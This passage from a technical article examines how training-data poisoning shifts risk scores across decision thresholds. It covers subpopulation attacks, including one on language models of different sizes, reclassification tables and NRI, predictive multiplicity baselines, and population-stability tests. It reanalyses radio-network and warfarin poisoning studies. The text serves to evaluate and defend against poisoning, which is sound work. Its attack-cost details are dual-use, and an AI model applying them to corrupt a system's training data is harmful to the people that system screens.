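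Many of the flips, including some where the clean score was far from 0.5, required changing less than 2% of the training labels. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, found much the same when they deleted examples instead. Predictions near the threshold were generally easier to flip, but many confident ones also depended on a small set of examples. In one case, the model wrongly classed a favourable film review as negative until they deleted a single training review, which also mentioned sex and drugs but was otherwise quite different.

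Both studies pick the best set of examples for each entity separately, but a real attacker has to use one set of poisoned data for all entities. The results therefore show how fragile each entity's category is, but they can't be added up into a reclassification rate.

To rule out a crossing, an evaluator needs a guaranteed limit on the entity's shift that is smaller than its margin. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, give such limits for models that predict the median of many votes. An attacker has to change many votes to move the median past a given value. The method could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions with 1% of the training set corrupted, and up to 30% with 4% corrupted. The guarantees do not apply to an ordinary ridge or logistic model.

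### Fixed scores and percentile ranks

Percentile thresholds respond to the same attack differently from the fixed scores discussed so far, and some security scores come in both forms. The code-hosting company GitHub (2024) gives the example of a software flaw with an Exploit Prediction Scoring System score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile. The score is the estimated chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, and the percentile means that 95% of other flaws are less likely to be exploited. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, has a guide to using the probabilities as one input to a decision and another to using the percentiles to adjust the decision afterwards. If poisoning halved every probability, only the first method would give different answers.

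An entity's percentile category changes only if its rank changes. Two entities swap places when poisoning lowers the higher-scoring one, relative to the other, by more than the gap between their clean scores. In the worked example, higher x still means a higher score after poisoning, so an operator who reviews the top sixth selects the same 167 entities as before, and the threshold drops from 0.7 to about 0.51. With fixed thresholds, the same attack emptied the "high" category.

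That protection disappears if the slope changes sign. In the variant where the clean training data sat at 0.25 and 0.75, two poisoned points made the line slope slightly downwards. The top sixth then consists of the entities with the lowest x, which used to be the safest.

A linear model with one feature can only keep the order of the entities, reverse it or give them all the same score, but a model with two features can reorder some entities and not others. Suppose a model scores logins on whether the device is new and whether the hour is unusual. It trains on twelve clean examples, three for each combination of the two features, with labels equal to the clean scores in the table. An attacker adds two logins from a new device at a usual hour and labels both 0, for a poisoning rate of 14%. Least squares then gives the following scores.

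| Kind of login | Clean score | Poisoned score | Fixed threshold at 0.5 | Review of the top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar device, usual hour | 0.200 | 0.133 | Stays below | Stays out |
| New device, usual hour | 0.600 | 0.400 | Drops below | Drops out |
| Familiar device, unusual hour | 0.400 | 0.467 | Stays below | Moves in |
| New device, unusual hour | 0.800 | 0.733 | Stays above | Stays in |

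If the system scores 100 logins of each kind, the shift changes the classification of 100 logins under the fixed threshold and 200 under the percentile threshold. Reviewers who check the top half now miss the logins from new devices and instead review those of people working late on their own laptops. A percentile threshold is therefore safer when a shift affects all logins equally, but it can be worse when the shift is uneven.

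### When the owner resets the threshold

An owner who notices that the "high" category is empty may lower the threshold until the category is back to its old size, which amounts to switching to a percentile. In the one-feature example, this restores exactly the right entities. In the login example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 until half of the logins are above it again lets in the unusual-hour logins but still leaves out the new-device ones.

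The owner may also set the threshold on data that contains the attacker's own entries. Suppose the owner wants to flag the top share q of n genuine entities, but the list of scores also includes p fake ones, all above the threshold. There are q(n + p) places, and the fakes take p of them. The share of genuine entities flagged falls to

q − (1 − q)·p/n

If the top category holds the highest-scoring sixth of entities (q = 1/6), adding 20 high-scoring fakes to 1,000 genuine entities lowers the share of genuine entities that reach it from 16.7% to 15.0%. Seventeen genuine entities drop out, even if the model has not been poisoned. A small category takes far fewer fakes to fill. In the login-monitoring system with room for 10 alerts a day, ten high-scoring fakes a day would take every place, although the reviewers would see them.

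*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) treats tampering with calibration data as an attack in its own right. Conformal prediction lists the plausible labels for a case so that the list contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The cut-off for the list is a quantile of scores on a separate calibration set. An attacker who alters that set can move the quantile so that the system rejects true labels more often than the chosen rate allows. To prevent this, the paper assumes a limit on the tampering, computes the most cautious quantile the original data could have had, and uses it as the cut-off.

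Some owners instead pick the threshold that gives the best results on the training data. Yang and colleagues did this in the study of deleted examples, where hate speech was rare and the best threshold was 0.25. Poisoned labels can then move both the scores and the threshold.

### Scores that move while accuracy stands still

The Spambase results show how little a single threshold may reveal. As the poisoning budget grew from 5% to 20%, the attacker's loss, averaged over the roughly 1,380 clean training emails, rose from 0.66 to 0.72, while accuracy barely changed. Scoring every email 0.5 would give an average loss of 0.69, so by this measure the poisoned model went from slightly better than an uninformative model to slightly worse.

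The Matthews correlation coefficient was close to zero at budgets of 10% and above. A model that calls nearly every email legitimate would fit these figures. It would be right about 61% of the time, because 39% of the emails are spam. More poisoning could then push the score of a real spam email from 0.4 to 0.2 without changing its class. Costa and colleagues caution that they measured the loss on training emails and the accuracy on test emails, and that the two need not move together.

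The suggestion that larger margins protect a dataset is plausible but untested, and research on attacks against particular groups gives some reason to doubt that margins are the whole explanation.

### Why one group can take most of the harm

Poisoned examples most affect the entities that resemble them, and entities that resemble each other tend to have similar scores. A whole group can therefore cross a threshold together while scores in the rest of the population hardly change. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi et al., 2020) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker chooses a group, either by known traits such as age and education or with a clustering algorithm, then adds mislabeled examples that resemble its members. The aim is to raise the error rate within the group, including for members the attacker has never seen, without changing it elsewhere.

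One experiment trained a neural network on 7,000 photos to classify faces by gender. Adding 29 poisoned photos, about 0.4% of the total, raised the error rate in one group by 50 percentage points. Across the five groups hit hardest, the error rate rose by an average of 38.5 points, compared with 2.9 points for everyone outside the group under attack. Another model used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Adding two poisoned examples for every genuine example of a Black woman who had finished high school lowered the model's accuracy for that group from 91.4% to 76.7%.

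These are the worst results from many groups, some with few test cases, so part of the apparent damage is probably due to chance. Even real damage of this size would barely affect an average. If a group makes up 1% of the population and its error rate rises by 50 percentage points, the overall error rate rises by only half a point.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that the problem is unavoidable for some models. Suppose a model's predictions for each group depend only on the training examples from that group. If n training examples are divided among k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k of them, so an attacker can override its genuine labels with at most n/k poisoned examples. With 100 groups, that is at most 1% of the size of the training set. Real models share information between groups to varying degrees, so the theorem describes an extreme case.

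Groups differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how many poisoned examples it took to make a linear classifier get at least half of a group wrong. They tested 12,317 groups in artificial data and 2,736 in the census data. Nearly every group was easy to attack when the classes overlapped heavily, but the difficulty varied widely when the classes were well separated. In one such dataset, the easiest of the four groups illustrated required poisoned examples equal to just over 5% of the clean training set, and the hardest required nearly 36%.

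Rose and colleagues looked for models that misclassified a group but otherwise fitted the clean data as well as possible, then measured how much worse they fitted than the clean model. This difference predicted how hard the group was to attack. If genuine examples of the same class surround a group, a straight boundary cannot misclassify the group without misclassifying its neighbours, so the attacker has to outweigh them as well. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy and loss on it, which are related to its margin, correlated strongly with difficulty. Two groups of similar size lay at about the same distance from the decision boundary, but one needed twice as many poisoned examples as the other.

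The number of poisoned examples needed to attack a group is hard to guess from the group's description. Two groups of women in clerical jobs differed only in whether the census listed them as "unmarried" or "not in family", and the clean model classified both perfectly. Attacking the "unmarried" group took poisoned examples equal to 2% of the training set (roughly 300), while attacking the "not in family" group took 7% (roughly 1,100). An evaluator who wants to know which groups are exposed has to simulate the attack on each one.

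Rose and colleagues studied only linear classifiers. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on models of different sizes and found that poisoning generally did more damage to larger ones. The difference was largest for medium-sized groups. In a dataset of online comments, one group had 314 training examples, all non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists. When the attack left two wrong labels for every right one, accuracy on the group fell by 2 points in the smallest language model and by 82 points in a larger one. A small model has to treat these comments much like any others, whereas a larger one can learn a separate rule for them, which the attacker can then corrupt.

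The smallest groups were hard to poison at any model size, even though they are the easiest targets under the theorem. The theorem assumes that the model has learned a separate rule for every group. Gupta and colleagues think their models did not generalise across members of the very small groups, so wrong labels on some members had little effect on the others.

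## Measuring reclassification against ordinary model variation

An evaluator can count the entities an attack would reclassify by poisoning a copy of the system, scoring the same entities with the clean and poisoned models, and comparing the categories. The count needs a baseline, because two clean models trained on slightly different data also classify some entities differently.

### Building a reclassification table

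The evaluator first splits the data into a training set and a held-out set that neither the clean nor the poisoned model learns from. Held-out entities make a fairer test because a flexible model can memorise its training labels, which keeps the scores of those examples from changing. Both models train with the same features, penalty and random seed (the number that fixes any random choices during training). If the owner would normally choose the penalty from the data, however, each run should select it again, since poisoning can influence the choice.

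Both models then score every held-out entity, and the evaluator sorts the scores into categories the way the operator would, recomputing any percentile threshold for each model. A *reclassification table* counts the entities in each combination of clean-model and poisoned-model category. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) describes the table's use in medicine, where it shows how many patients would change risk group if a model included a new test.

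This is the table for the worked example, with 1,000 entities, thresholds at 0.4 and 0.7, and two poisoned points at x = 1.

| Category under the clean model | Low when poisoned | Medium when poisoned | High when poisoned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 333 | 0 | 0 | 333 |
| Medium | 205 | 295 | 0 | 500 |
| High | 0 | 167 | 0 | 167 |
| Total | 538 | 462 | 0 | 1,000 |

The 372 entities off the diagonal give a reclassification rate of 37%, and all of them moved down. They include 41% of the "medium" entities and all of the "high" ones.

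One table describes only one split of the data, so the evaluator should repeat the whole procedure over several splits and seeds, then report the average and spread of each cell. The search for poisoned examples should also be rerun each time, because examples designed for one training set may do less damage in another.

### One attack, several answers

Studies measure the effect of poisoning in different ways, and the results can differ widely even for the same attack. These are four measures of the worked example.

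| What the measure counts | Share of entities |
|---|---|
| Score changes by at least 10% of its own value | 88% |
| Score changes by at least 0.1 | 56% |
| Category changes | 37% |
| Score changes by at least 50% of its own value | 0% |

A relative measure is sensitive to small changes in low scores. The score of the entity at x = 0.12 falls from 0.272 to 0.245, just over 10%, although the entity was already in the "low" category and far from any threshold. The largest relative fall is 29%, so the attack affects almost every entity if the cutoff is a 10% change and none if it is 50%.

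An absolute measure of the shift in score is no better at identifying which entities change category. In the example, 104 entities change category with a shift of less than 0.1, while 295 shift by more than 0.1 and stay "medium".

The MSE also doesn't measure whether any entity changed category. The average squared shift in the worked example is 0.017. It would be the same if the attack had instead raised every "high" score by 0.2 and lowered every "low" score by 0.18, but no entity would change category.

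On held-out data, the rise in MSE need not equal the average squared shift in scores, and the MSE can even stay constant while many entities change category. Suppose the clean model scores every held-out entity 0.1 too high, and poisoning lowers every score by 0.2. Every score is now 0.1 too low, so the MSE is unchanged. If the scores are spread as in the worked example, half of the entities change category.

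### Net reclassification improvement

The reclassification rate counts all moves equally, but it matters whether the transmitter that drops out of the "high" category is hostile or civilian. An evaluator who knows which held-out entities were dangerous can use a measure from medical statistics, the *net reclassification improvement* (NRI). Pencina and colleagues proposed it in 2008 to judge whether a new model sorts patients into risk groups better than an old one. In their setting, an "event" is a patient who develops the disease.

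NRI for events = P(up | event) − P(down | event)

NRI for non-events = P(down | non-event) − P(up | non-event)

Here P(up | event) is the share of events that the new model places in a higher category. The overall NRI is the sum of the two lines.

*A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* (Mühlenbruch, Kuxhaus and colleagues, 2015) includes an example with 21,846 people and five categories of diabetes risk. Of the 727 people who developed diabetes, adding family history to the model moved 134 to a higher category and 89 to a lower one, for an NRI of 0.062. Among the others, 2,582 moved down and 1,782 moved up, for an NRI of 0.038. The overall NRI is 0.10, although 21% of participants changed category.

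To measure the harm from poisoning, an evaluator can treat the clean model as the old one and the poisoned model as the new one, and reverse the signs:

harm among dangerous entities = P(down | dangerous) − P(up | dangerous)

harm among harmless entities = P(up | harmless) − P(down | harmless)

Suppose each clean score in the worked example is the true chance that the entity is dangerous. About 500 of the 1,000 entities are dangerous, and 220 of those drop a category, so the harm among them is 0.44. Of the 500 harmless entities, 152 also drop, so the harm among them is −0.30. The attack makes the system worse at finding threats but also reduces false alarms, and the sum of the two figures, 0.14, measures neither effect.

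### Faults of the measure

*Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (Enserro and Miller, 2025) points out that people often misread the overall NRI as a percentage. It is the sum of two proportions, each from a different group, so it can range from −2 to +2. For example, *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model, the LACE+ index* (Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues, 2021) compared models that predict which patients will have an unplanned return to a Swiss hospital within 30 days. Relative to a Swiss model, Epic's commercial model had an overall NRI of 0.043, and the Canadian LACE+ index had one of 0.042.

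For LACE+, the components were 1% for patients who returned and 3% for those who did not. For the Epic model, they were +72% and −67%, because it generally gave higher scores and moved most patients up whether they returned or not. On net, it moved 845 of the 1,181 patients who returned correctly and about 14,700 of the 21,935 others wrongly. Cook advises researchers always to report the two components separately.

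Each component is a difference, so moves in opposite directions cancel. In the example of logins under a percentile threshold, poisoning moved 100 new-device logins out of the top half and 100 unusual-hour logins into it. If the clean scores are the true chances of danger, 60 dangerous logins moved out and 40 moved in. The harm is 20 out of 200, or 0.10, even though half of all logins changed category. In *Predicting Lifetime Risk of Kidney Failure*, Enoki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2026) report a net 1,889 wrong moves among simulated people who did not reach advanced kidney disease, which is the difference between 11,251 wrong moves and 9,362 right ones.

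The result also depends on the number of categories and where the thresholds lie. *Risk categorization for calculating net reclassification improvement* (Takahara, Katakami and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a second blood measurement improved diabetes screening in 1,404 men, with thresholds at 3% and 11%. Its table has enough detail to repeat the calculation with either threshold alone.

| Thresholds | Men who changed category | Overall NRI |
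|---|---|---|
| 3% and 11% | 261 (19%) | 0.161 |
| 3% only | 178 (13%) | 0.122 |
| 11% only | 88 (6%) | 0.054 |

The scores are identical in all three rows. The reclassification rate has the same weakness, since extra thresholds can only increase the number of entities that change category. An evaluator should therefore use the thresholds the operator acts on and fix them before running the experiment. Results based on thresholds that researchers chose themselves deserve some suspicion. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* found the largest NRIs in studies with three cut-offs, and fewer than a third of the studies reported reclassification in full.

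A version without categories avoids this choice by counting every rise or fall, however small. It fails badly in the worked example, where almost every score falls. A fall counts as −1 for dangerous entities and +1 for harmless ones, so the total is zero.

Poor calibration is a more serious problem. A model is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies. Cook reports that when models are poorly calibrated, the NRI can show an improvement where none exists. Poisoning often ruins calibration, so the NRI is least trustworthy for poisoned models. The Brier score, which is the MSE of predicted probabilities against outcomes of 0 or 1, does not have this fault, so the MSE belongs in the report after all, next to the reclassification table.

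The usual formulas for the uncertainty of an NRI are unreliable too. In simulations by Enserro and Miller, they worked only when the new information had a strong effect. The *bootstrap* did better. It draws a new sample of entities from the test set, with replacement, recalculates the measure, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Dangerous entities are usually scarce, so their component of the NRI is less certain. In the diabetes study, the 95% interval ran from 0.022 to 0.102 for the 727 cases but only from 0.032 to 0.044 for the 21,119 others.

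Such an interval accounts for chance in which entities ended up in the test set. It treats both models as fixed, so it leaves out how much the results would change if the owner retrained them.

### How much clean models disagree

Models that predict about equally well can still give different answers for the same individual, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, take the most accurate model of a given type as the reference. Its competitors are all models of that type whose error rate is at most slightly higher, for example by one percentage point. They define two measures:

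*ambiguity* = the share of entities that at least one competitor puts in a different class from the reference model

*discrepancy* = the largest share that any single competitor puts in a different class

Ambiguity and discrepancy can differ greatly. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 data points and four linear classifiers, each of which gets a different 25 points wrong. Any two classifiers disagree on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. On every point, one classifier disagrees with the other three, so the ambiguity is 100%.

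They then measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight datasets about people in the US justice system. One dataset covered 5,380 people and came from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. The best linear model predicted rearrest with an error rate of 33%. Among linear models with error rates up to one percentage point higher, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Replacing the best model with one almost as accurate could therefore have changed the prediction for about one person in six, with no attacker involved. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

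To compute ambiguity, Marx and colleagues took each person in turn and searched for the most accurate model that disagreed with the reference model about that person. They also tried an easier method, fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties. On the COMPAS data, the easier method found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, so ordinary retraining finds only part of the possible disagreement.

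With only two classes, the share of entities on which two models disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because exactly one model is wrong in each disagreement. Two models with error rates of 2% and 3% can disagree on at most 5% of entities. If a poisoned model disagrees with the first model on 10% of entities, its error rate must be at least 8%, and ordinary variation among models with error rates of 2% to 3% cannot explain the disagreement. When both models have error rates of 33%, the limit is about two thirds, which rules out very little.

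Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, extend the two measures to risk scores. They count a disagreement when a competitor's score differs from the reference model's by at least a chosen amount. They also define the *viable prediction range* as the range from the lowest to the highest score that any competitor gives an entity. In one illustration, two models classify every case the same way but give one case scores of 9% and 40%.

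They report the following results for three real tasks, counting differences of at least 0.2 and allowing competing models a loss up to 0.01 above the best.

| Task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

In the apnea data, nearly every patient could get a substantially different score from at least one competing model, but no single competing model would give substantially different scores to more than 1.2% of patients. Ambiguity counts the patients affected by any competing model. A poisoned model is a single model, so comparing its reclassification rate with ambiguity would make almost any attack look ordinary. Discrepancy is a closer comparison because it counts the patients affected by one model, though it uses the competing model that affects the most patients.

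Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that disagreement between models was high for scores near 50% and low for people whose features many others shared. In the rearrest data, ambiguity was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. An evaluator who suspects an attack on one group therefore needs a baseline for that group, because the average may be far too low or too high.

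### Choosing a fair baseline

An evaluator mainly wants to know what usually happens when someone retrains the model, so average measures are more suitable than worst-case ones, which show how much an ill-chosen competing model could change decisions. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists pairwise disagreement, which is how often two models make different decisions about the same entity. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) uses "obscurity", the average disagreement between the best model and its competitors. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that multiplicity may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, even with many competing models, because their predictions can largely overlap.

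The evaluator also needs a realistic set of clean models. Changing only the random seed is not enough for ridge or logistic regression, which give the same answer every time on the same data. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes a better method, in which medical statisticians resample the training data with replacement, fit a new model to each sample and report how much each person's score varies. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) found that this variation is often considerable, and they recommend checking it whenever anyone develops a model.

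Developers' choices add further variation. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* compared models tuned towards different goals. Many gave the same person quite different scores, yet they mostly agreed on more than 70% of classifications. Even without poisoning, such models could therefore disagree about a quarter of patients.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with higher capacity disagreed less across several medical tasks because they were more accurate. Gupta and colleagues found that poisoning generally did more damage to larger models. If both results hold for the same system, larger models would have lower baseline disagreement and a larger poisoning effect. Nobody appears to have tested the two together, and the studies used different kinds of data.

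### Disagreement that only a threshold creates

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, object to all measures that count changes of class because they can exaggerate how much models disagree. If one model gives an entity a score of 0.49 and another gives it 0.51, the scores are nearly identical, but a threshold of 0.5 puts the entity in different classes.

They propose a measure based on information theory that uses the scores themselves. It measures how much information an entity's scores give about which model produced them. With two classes, the result ranges from 1, when all models give the same score, to 2, when each class receives a score of 1 from at least one model. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 give 1.0002, while scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give about 1.44.

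The objection is sound if the aim is to describe the models, but it is weaker for an operator who acts on categories, because an entity at 0.51 gets the full treatment for "high risk" and one at 0.49 does not. Reporting the size of the shift among entities that crossed a threshold answers both concerns. In the worked example, the scores of the 372 reclassified entities fell by 0.15 on average and by at least 0.076, so none crossed because of a tiny shift.

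### What population stability tests can miss

Many organisations already check whether their scores have drifted, and an owner might hope that such a check would reveal poisoning. Banks, for example, test whether current customers still resemble those whose data the bank used to build its model. The most common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, define as

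PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of customers in category j when the bank built the model, and Pⱼ is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

The weaker version of the attack in the worked example, a tenth as strong, moved 13 entities from "medium" to "low" and 33 from "high" to "medium". The PSI was 0.009, far below 0.1, although the "high" category lost a fifth of its entities. The full attack emptied that category, which made the PSI infinite because the formula takes the logarithm of zero. The owner would notice an infinite PSI, but du Pisanie and colleagues found that it can also occur when a tiny category is empty by chance.

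The index compares category totals, so it cannot detect entities that swap categories. Under the percentile threshold in the login example, the top half always contains half of the logins, so the PSI is exactly zero even though half of the logins have changed category.

Opposing changes can also cancel in less contrived cases. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated a population of loan customers with fewer recent credit enquiries, which lowers the predicted risk, and more credit cards from other lenders, which raises it. The average predicted chance of default barely moved, from 9.92% to 9.69%. The PSI was 0.20 for the number of cards but only 0.019 for the risk groups. The two populations contain different simulated people, so nobody in the study changes category, but the same cancellation would hide individual people changing category.

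Another of their measures, the overlap, is more useful here. It is the sum, across categories, of the smaller of the old and new shares. When both models score the same entities, the number that stayed in a category can't exceed the smaller of its two totals, so one minus the overlap is the *minimum* share that changed category. In the worked example the overlap is 0.333 + 0.462 + 0, or about 0.795, so at least 20.5% must have changed category, and the true figure is 37%. An owner who has kept only the category totals can calculate the minimum, but needs the individual scores to find the actual rate.

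Du Pisanie and colleagues also draw random samples from the old distribution and count how often a sample's PSI is at least as large as the observed value. With 1,000 entities and three categories, the PSI exceeds roughly 0.006 by chance one time in twenty, so this test would flag the value of 0.009 even though it falls below the rule of thumb's threshold.

A larger sample makes the test more sensitive, sometimes to changes that do not matter. In one example with 100,000 customers, a standard test rejected the hypothesis that the population was stable because the share of men had risen from 50% to 50.5%. The tests also account for random variation in which customers apply. A poisoning experiment uses the same entities both times, so the relevant random variation comes from training.

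### Deciding whether the effect exceeds the baseline

If the clean and poisoned models are trained with the same settings, seed and data apart from the poisoned examples, and training is repeatable, then even one reclassified entity is an effect of the attack. A separate question is whether that effect is larger than the change the owner would see after retraining on clean data.

The simulation used for the PSI can be adapted to the second question by retraining models instead of redrawing customers. The evaluator trains many pairs of clean models on resampled data and records the reclassification rate within each pair. Each pair should consist of two fresh models, because pairs that share a model tend to have high or low rates together. If k of B clean pairs have a rate at least as high as the poisoned model's, a simple estimate of the probability of such a rate by chance is

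(k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 99 clean pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1%. A reasonable rule is that the effect of poisoning exceeds ordinary variation if its typical reclassification rate over several splits is higher than the rate in 95% of the clean pairs.

The worked example shows how high the baseline can be. Suppose the labels of its ten clean training points contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The density formula for estimating crossings then implies that two clean models trained on separate sets of labels would disagree about the category of roughly 13% of entities on average. About one pair of models in twenty would disagree on 30% or more. The full attack reclassifies 37% of entities, which exceeds the baseline. The weaker attack reclassifies fewer than 5%, which would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation between clean models. Ten training points are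 very few, and a larger clean training set would lower the baseline considerably.

The direction in which entities cross thresholds can reveal an attack that the reclassification rate does not. Two clean models trained the same way are interchangeable, so over many pairs the upward and downward moves from the first to the second should balance. The weaker attack moves entities down every time. If the net movement from the clean model to the poisoned one is downward in all 20 splits, the effect is systematic even though each net movement is small.

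The strength of the evidence here depends on the number of training runs, not the number of entities. A single retraining can lower hundreds of scores at once, so 372 entities whose scores move in the same direction within one run are not 372 independent observations.

Another control is to add genuine examples in place of the poisoned ones. Any 50 new examples change a model a little, so comparing the attack with 50 ordinary additions separates the effect of the poison from the effect of more data. The evaluator should also choose any groups for closer study in advance. Cook warns that analysing only patients whose old score was in the middle category can produce a large and statistically significant NRI even when all the changes are random.

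A reclassification rate below the worst-case discrepancy does not prove that a model is safe. If the poisoned model is almost as accurate as the clean one, it may be one of the competing models that define the discrepancy. On the COMPAS data, an attacker able to steer training towards the right competing model could have changed 17% of predictions while lowering accuracy by one percentage point. Random retraining would reach that model only by chance, whereas an attacker could aim for it.

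## What experiments on risk, dosage and loan scores found

Published experiments almost never include a reclassification table. Three report something similar, each for a different score: the risk that a radio transmitter is hostile, a patient's weekly dose of warfarin, and the chance that a borrower repays a loan. The loan experiment counts decisions directly. The other two report only how far scores or doses moved, so readers have to work out how those shifts affect categories.

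### Risk scores in a simulated radio network

Weerasinghe and colleagues simulated their network in OMNeT++, with fading signals, interference, background noise and limited radio range. They placed civilians, rogue agents and listening radios at random in a confined area. For each transmitter they used the three closest listeners, judged by signal strength. From each listener they took message length, transmission duration and the time between messages, averaged over five-minute periods. Twelve periods, three quantities and three listeners give 108 features. The carrier frequency, bandwidth and bit rate, which are fixed for each transmitter, bring the total to 111.

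The researchers trained a ridge regression model on 502 transmitters and tested it on 125. They gave the attacker the clean training data and the model's settings, which they admit exaggerates what a real attacker could do. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the attacker added about 125 poisoned examples. It made them by taking real examples, moving their labels to the opposite end of the scale, and then adjusting the examples to raise the model's error.

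The attack changed the assigned risk "by 50%" for 10.78% of transmitters and by at least 10% for 45.51%. Weerasinghe and colleagues infer that the attack may give a much lower risk to a transmitter that should get a high one, or the reverse. This is possible, but the two figures are not enough to show it.

The paper sets no thresholds and does not specify whether a 50% change means half of the clean score or 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much the choice between these two readings matters with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.6.

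| Change | If it is a share of the clean score | If it is points on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fall | Clean scores from 0.6 to 0.67 leave "high" | Clean scores from 0.6 to 0.7 leave "high" |
| 50% fall | Every "high" transmitter becomes "medium" | Every "high" transmitter becomes "medium" or "low" |
| 10% rise | Clean scores from 0.27 to 0.3 leave "low" | Clean scores from 0.2 to 0.3 leave "low" |
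| 50% rise | Clean scores from 0.2 to 0.3 leave "low" | Every "low" transmitter becomes "medium" or "high" |

If the change is measured in percentage points, every transmitter in the 10.78% must have changed category, because none of the three bands is 0.5 wide. This assumes that scores stay between 0 and 1, which a linear model does not guarantee. If the change is relative, possibly none of them changed category. For example, a score that rises from 0.1 to 0.15 has changed by 50% and is still "low". Low scores also need only a small absolute change to reach 50%, so the 10.78% could consist mostly of transmitters with low risk scores that barely moved.

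The MSE could help decide between the two readings. If 10.78% of transmitters moved by 0.5, the average squared shift is at least 0.1078 × 0.25, or 0.027. Because the ridge penalty in this experiment is tiny, the MSE on the clean training data should have risen by roughly that much or more. A much smaller rise would rule out the reading in points.

The paper also does not separate rises from falls, although a fall matters most for a hostile transmitter and a rise for a civilian.

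The researchers assigned each transmitter's true risk from its position in feature space, not from the simulator's record of which transmitters were rogue agents, so a rogue agent that behaved just like a civilian could have a low "true" risk. These labels are also probably easier to learn than those a real operator would have, because they follow from the features.

It is unclear which transmitters the percentages describe, but they may be ones the model had trained on. The percentages match 54 and 228 out of 501, and splitting all 627 transmitters five ways gives some training sets of exactly 501. They do not fit the 125 transmitters in the test set, since 10.78% of 125 is 13.5.

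An evaluator would need each test transmitter's clean and poisoned scores, and the thresholds an operator would use, to count how many transmitters crossed a threshold. A record of which transmitters were rogue agents would show how many of those crossings were dangerous. Weerasinghe and colleagues published their code and datasets, so someone could rerun the attack and save the scores.

### A misprint in the error figures

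The same paper tests the attack on other datasets, and some of its figures contradict each other. On house prices, it reports that poisoning raised the undefended model's MSE by 25.6%, and that a defended model trained on the same poisoned data had an MSE 87.27% lower than the undefended one. If the clean model's MSE is 1, the undefended model's is 1.256 and the defended model's is 0.16. The defended model would then have less than a sixth of the clean model's error despite training on poisoned data, although the paper finds that defended and undefended models perform about equally well without poisoning.

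The figures make more sense if 25.6 is a multiple mistakenly printed with a percent sign. In that case, the MSE rose by 25.6 times its clean value, or 2,560%, and the defended model's MSE is about 3.4 times the clean one. The figures for the other datasets also fit this explanation. In the table, the clean model's MSE is always 1.

| Dataset | Printed rise without a defence | Defended MSE if the rise is a percentage | Defended MSE if the rise is a multiple |
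|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 25.6% | 0.16 | 3.4 |
| Loan interest rates | 0.50% | 0.93 | 1.4 |
| Electricity grid stability | 0.46% | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| Computer performance | 20.75% | 0.23 | 4.2 |

Jagielski and colleagues, whose attack the radio study borrowed, increased a ridge model's MSE on house prices by a factor of 60. That is much closer to a multiple of 25.6 than to a rise of a quarter, so poisoning probably damaged the undefended models far more than the printed percentages indicate. For the radio network, the paper's text mentions only "a similar trend" and gives no figure for the rise in MSE, so the misprint is not enough to establish what its 50% means.

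### Warfarin doses

The right dose of warfarin varies widely between patients. Too much can cause bleeding, and too little can let a clot return. Jagielski and colleagues trained models to predict the weekly dose from demographic details, the reason for treatment, two genes and other medicines, encoded as 167 features. They split 1,400 patient records equally into training, validation and test sets, so each model learned from about 467 patients. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the attacker adds about 117 false records.

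The table gives their results for ridge regression and for LASSO, a linear model whose penalty can set some weights to exactly zero.

| Quantile | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting dose (mg a week) | 15.5 | 21 | 30 | 41.53 | 52.5 |
| Change under ridge | 31.54% | 87.50% | 150.99% | 274.18% | 459.63% |
| Change under LASSO | 37.20% | 93.49% | 139.31% | 224.08% | 358.89% |

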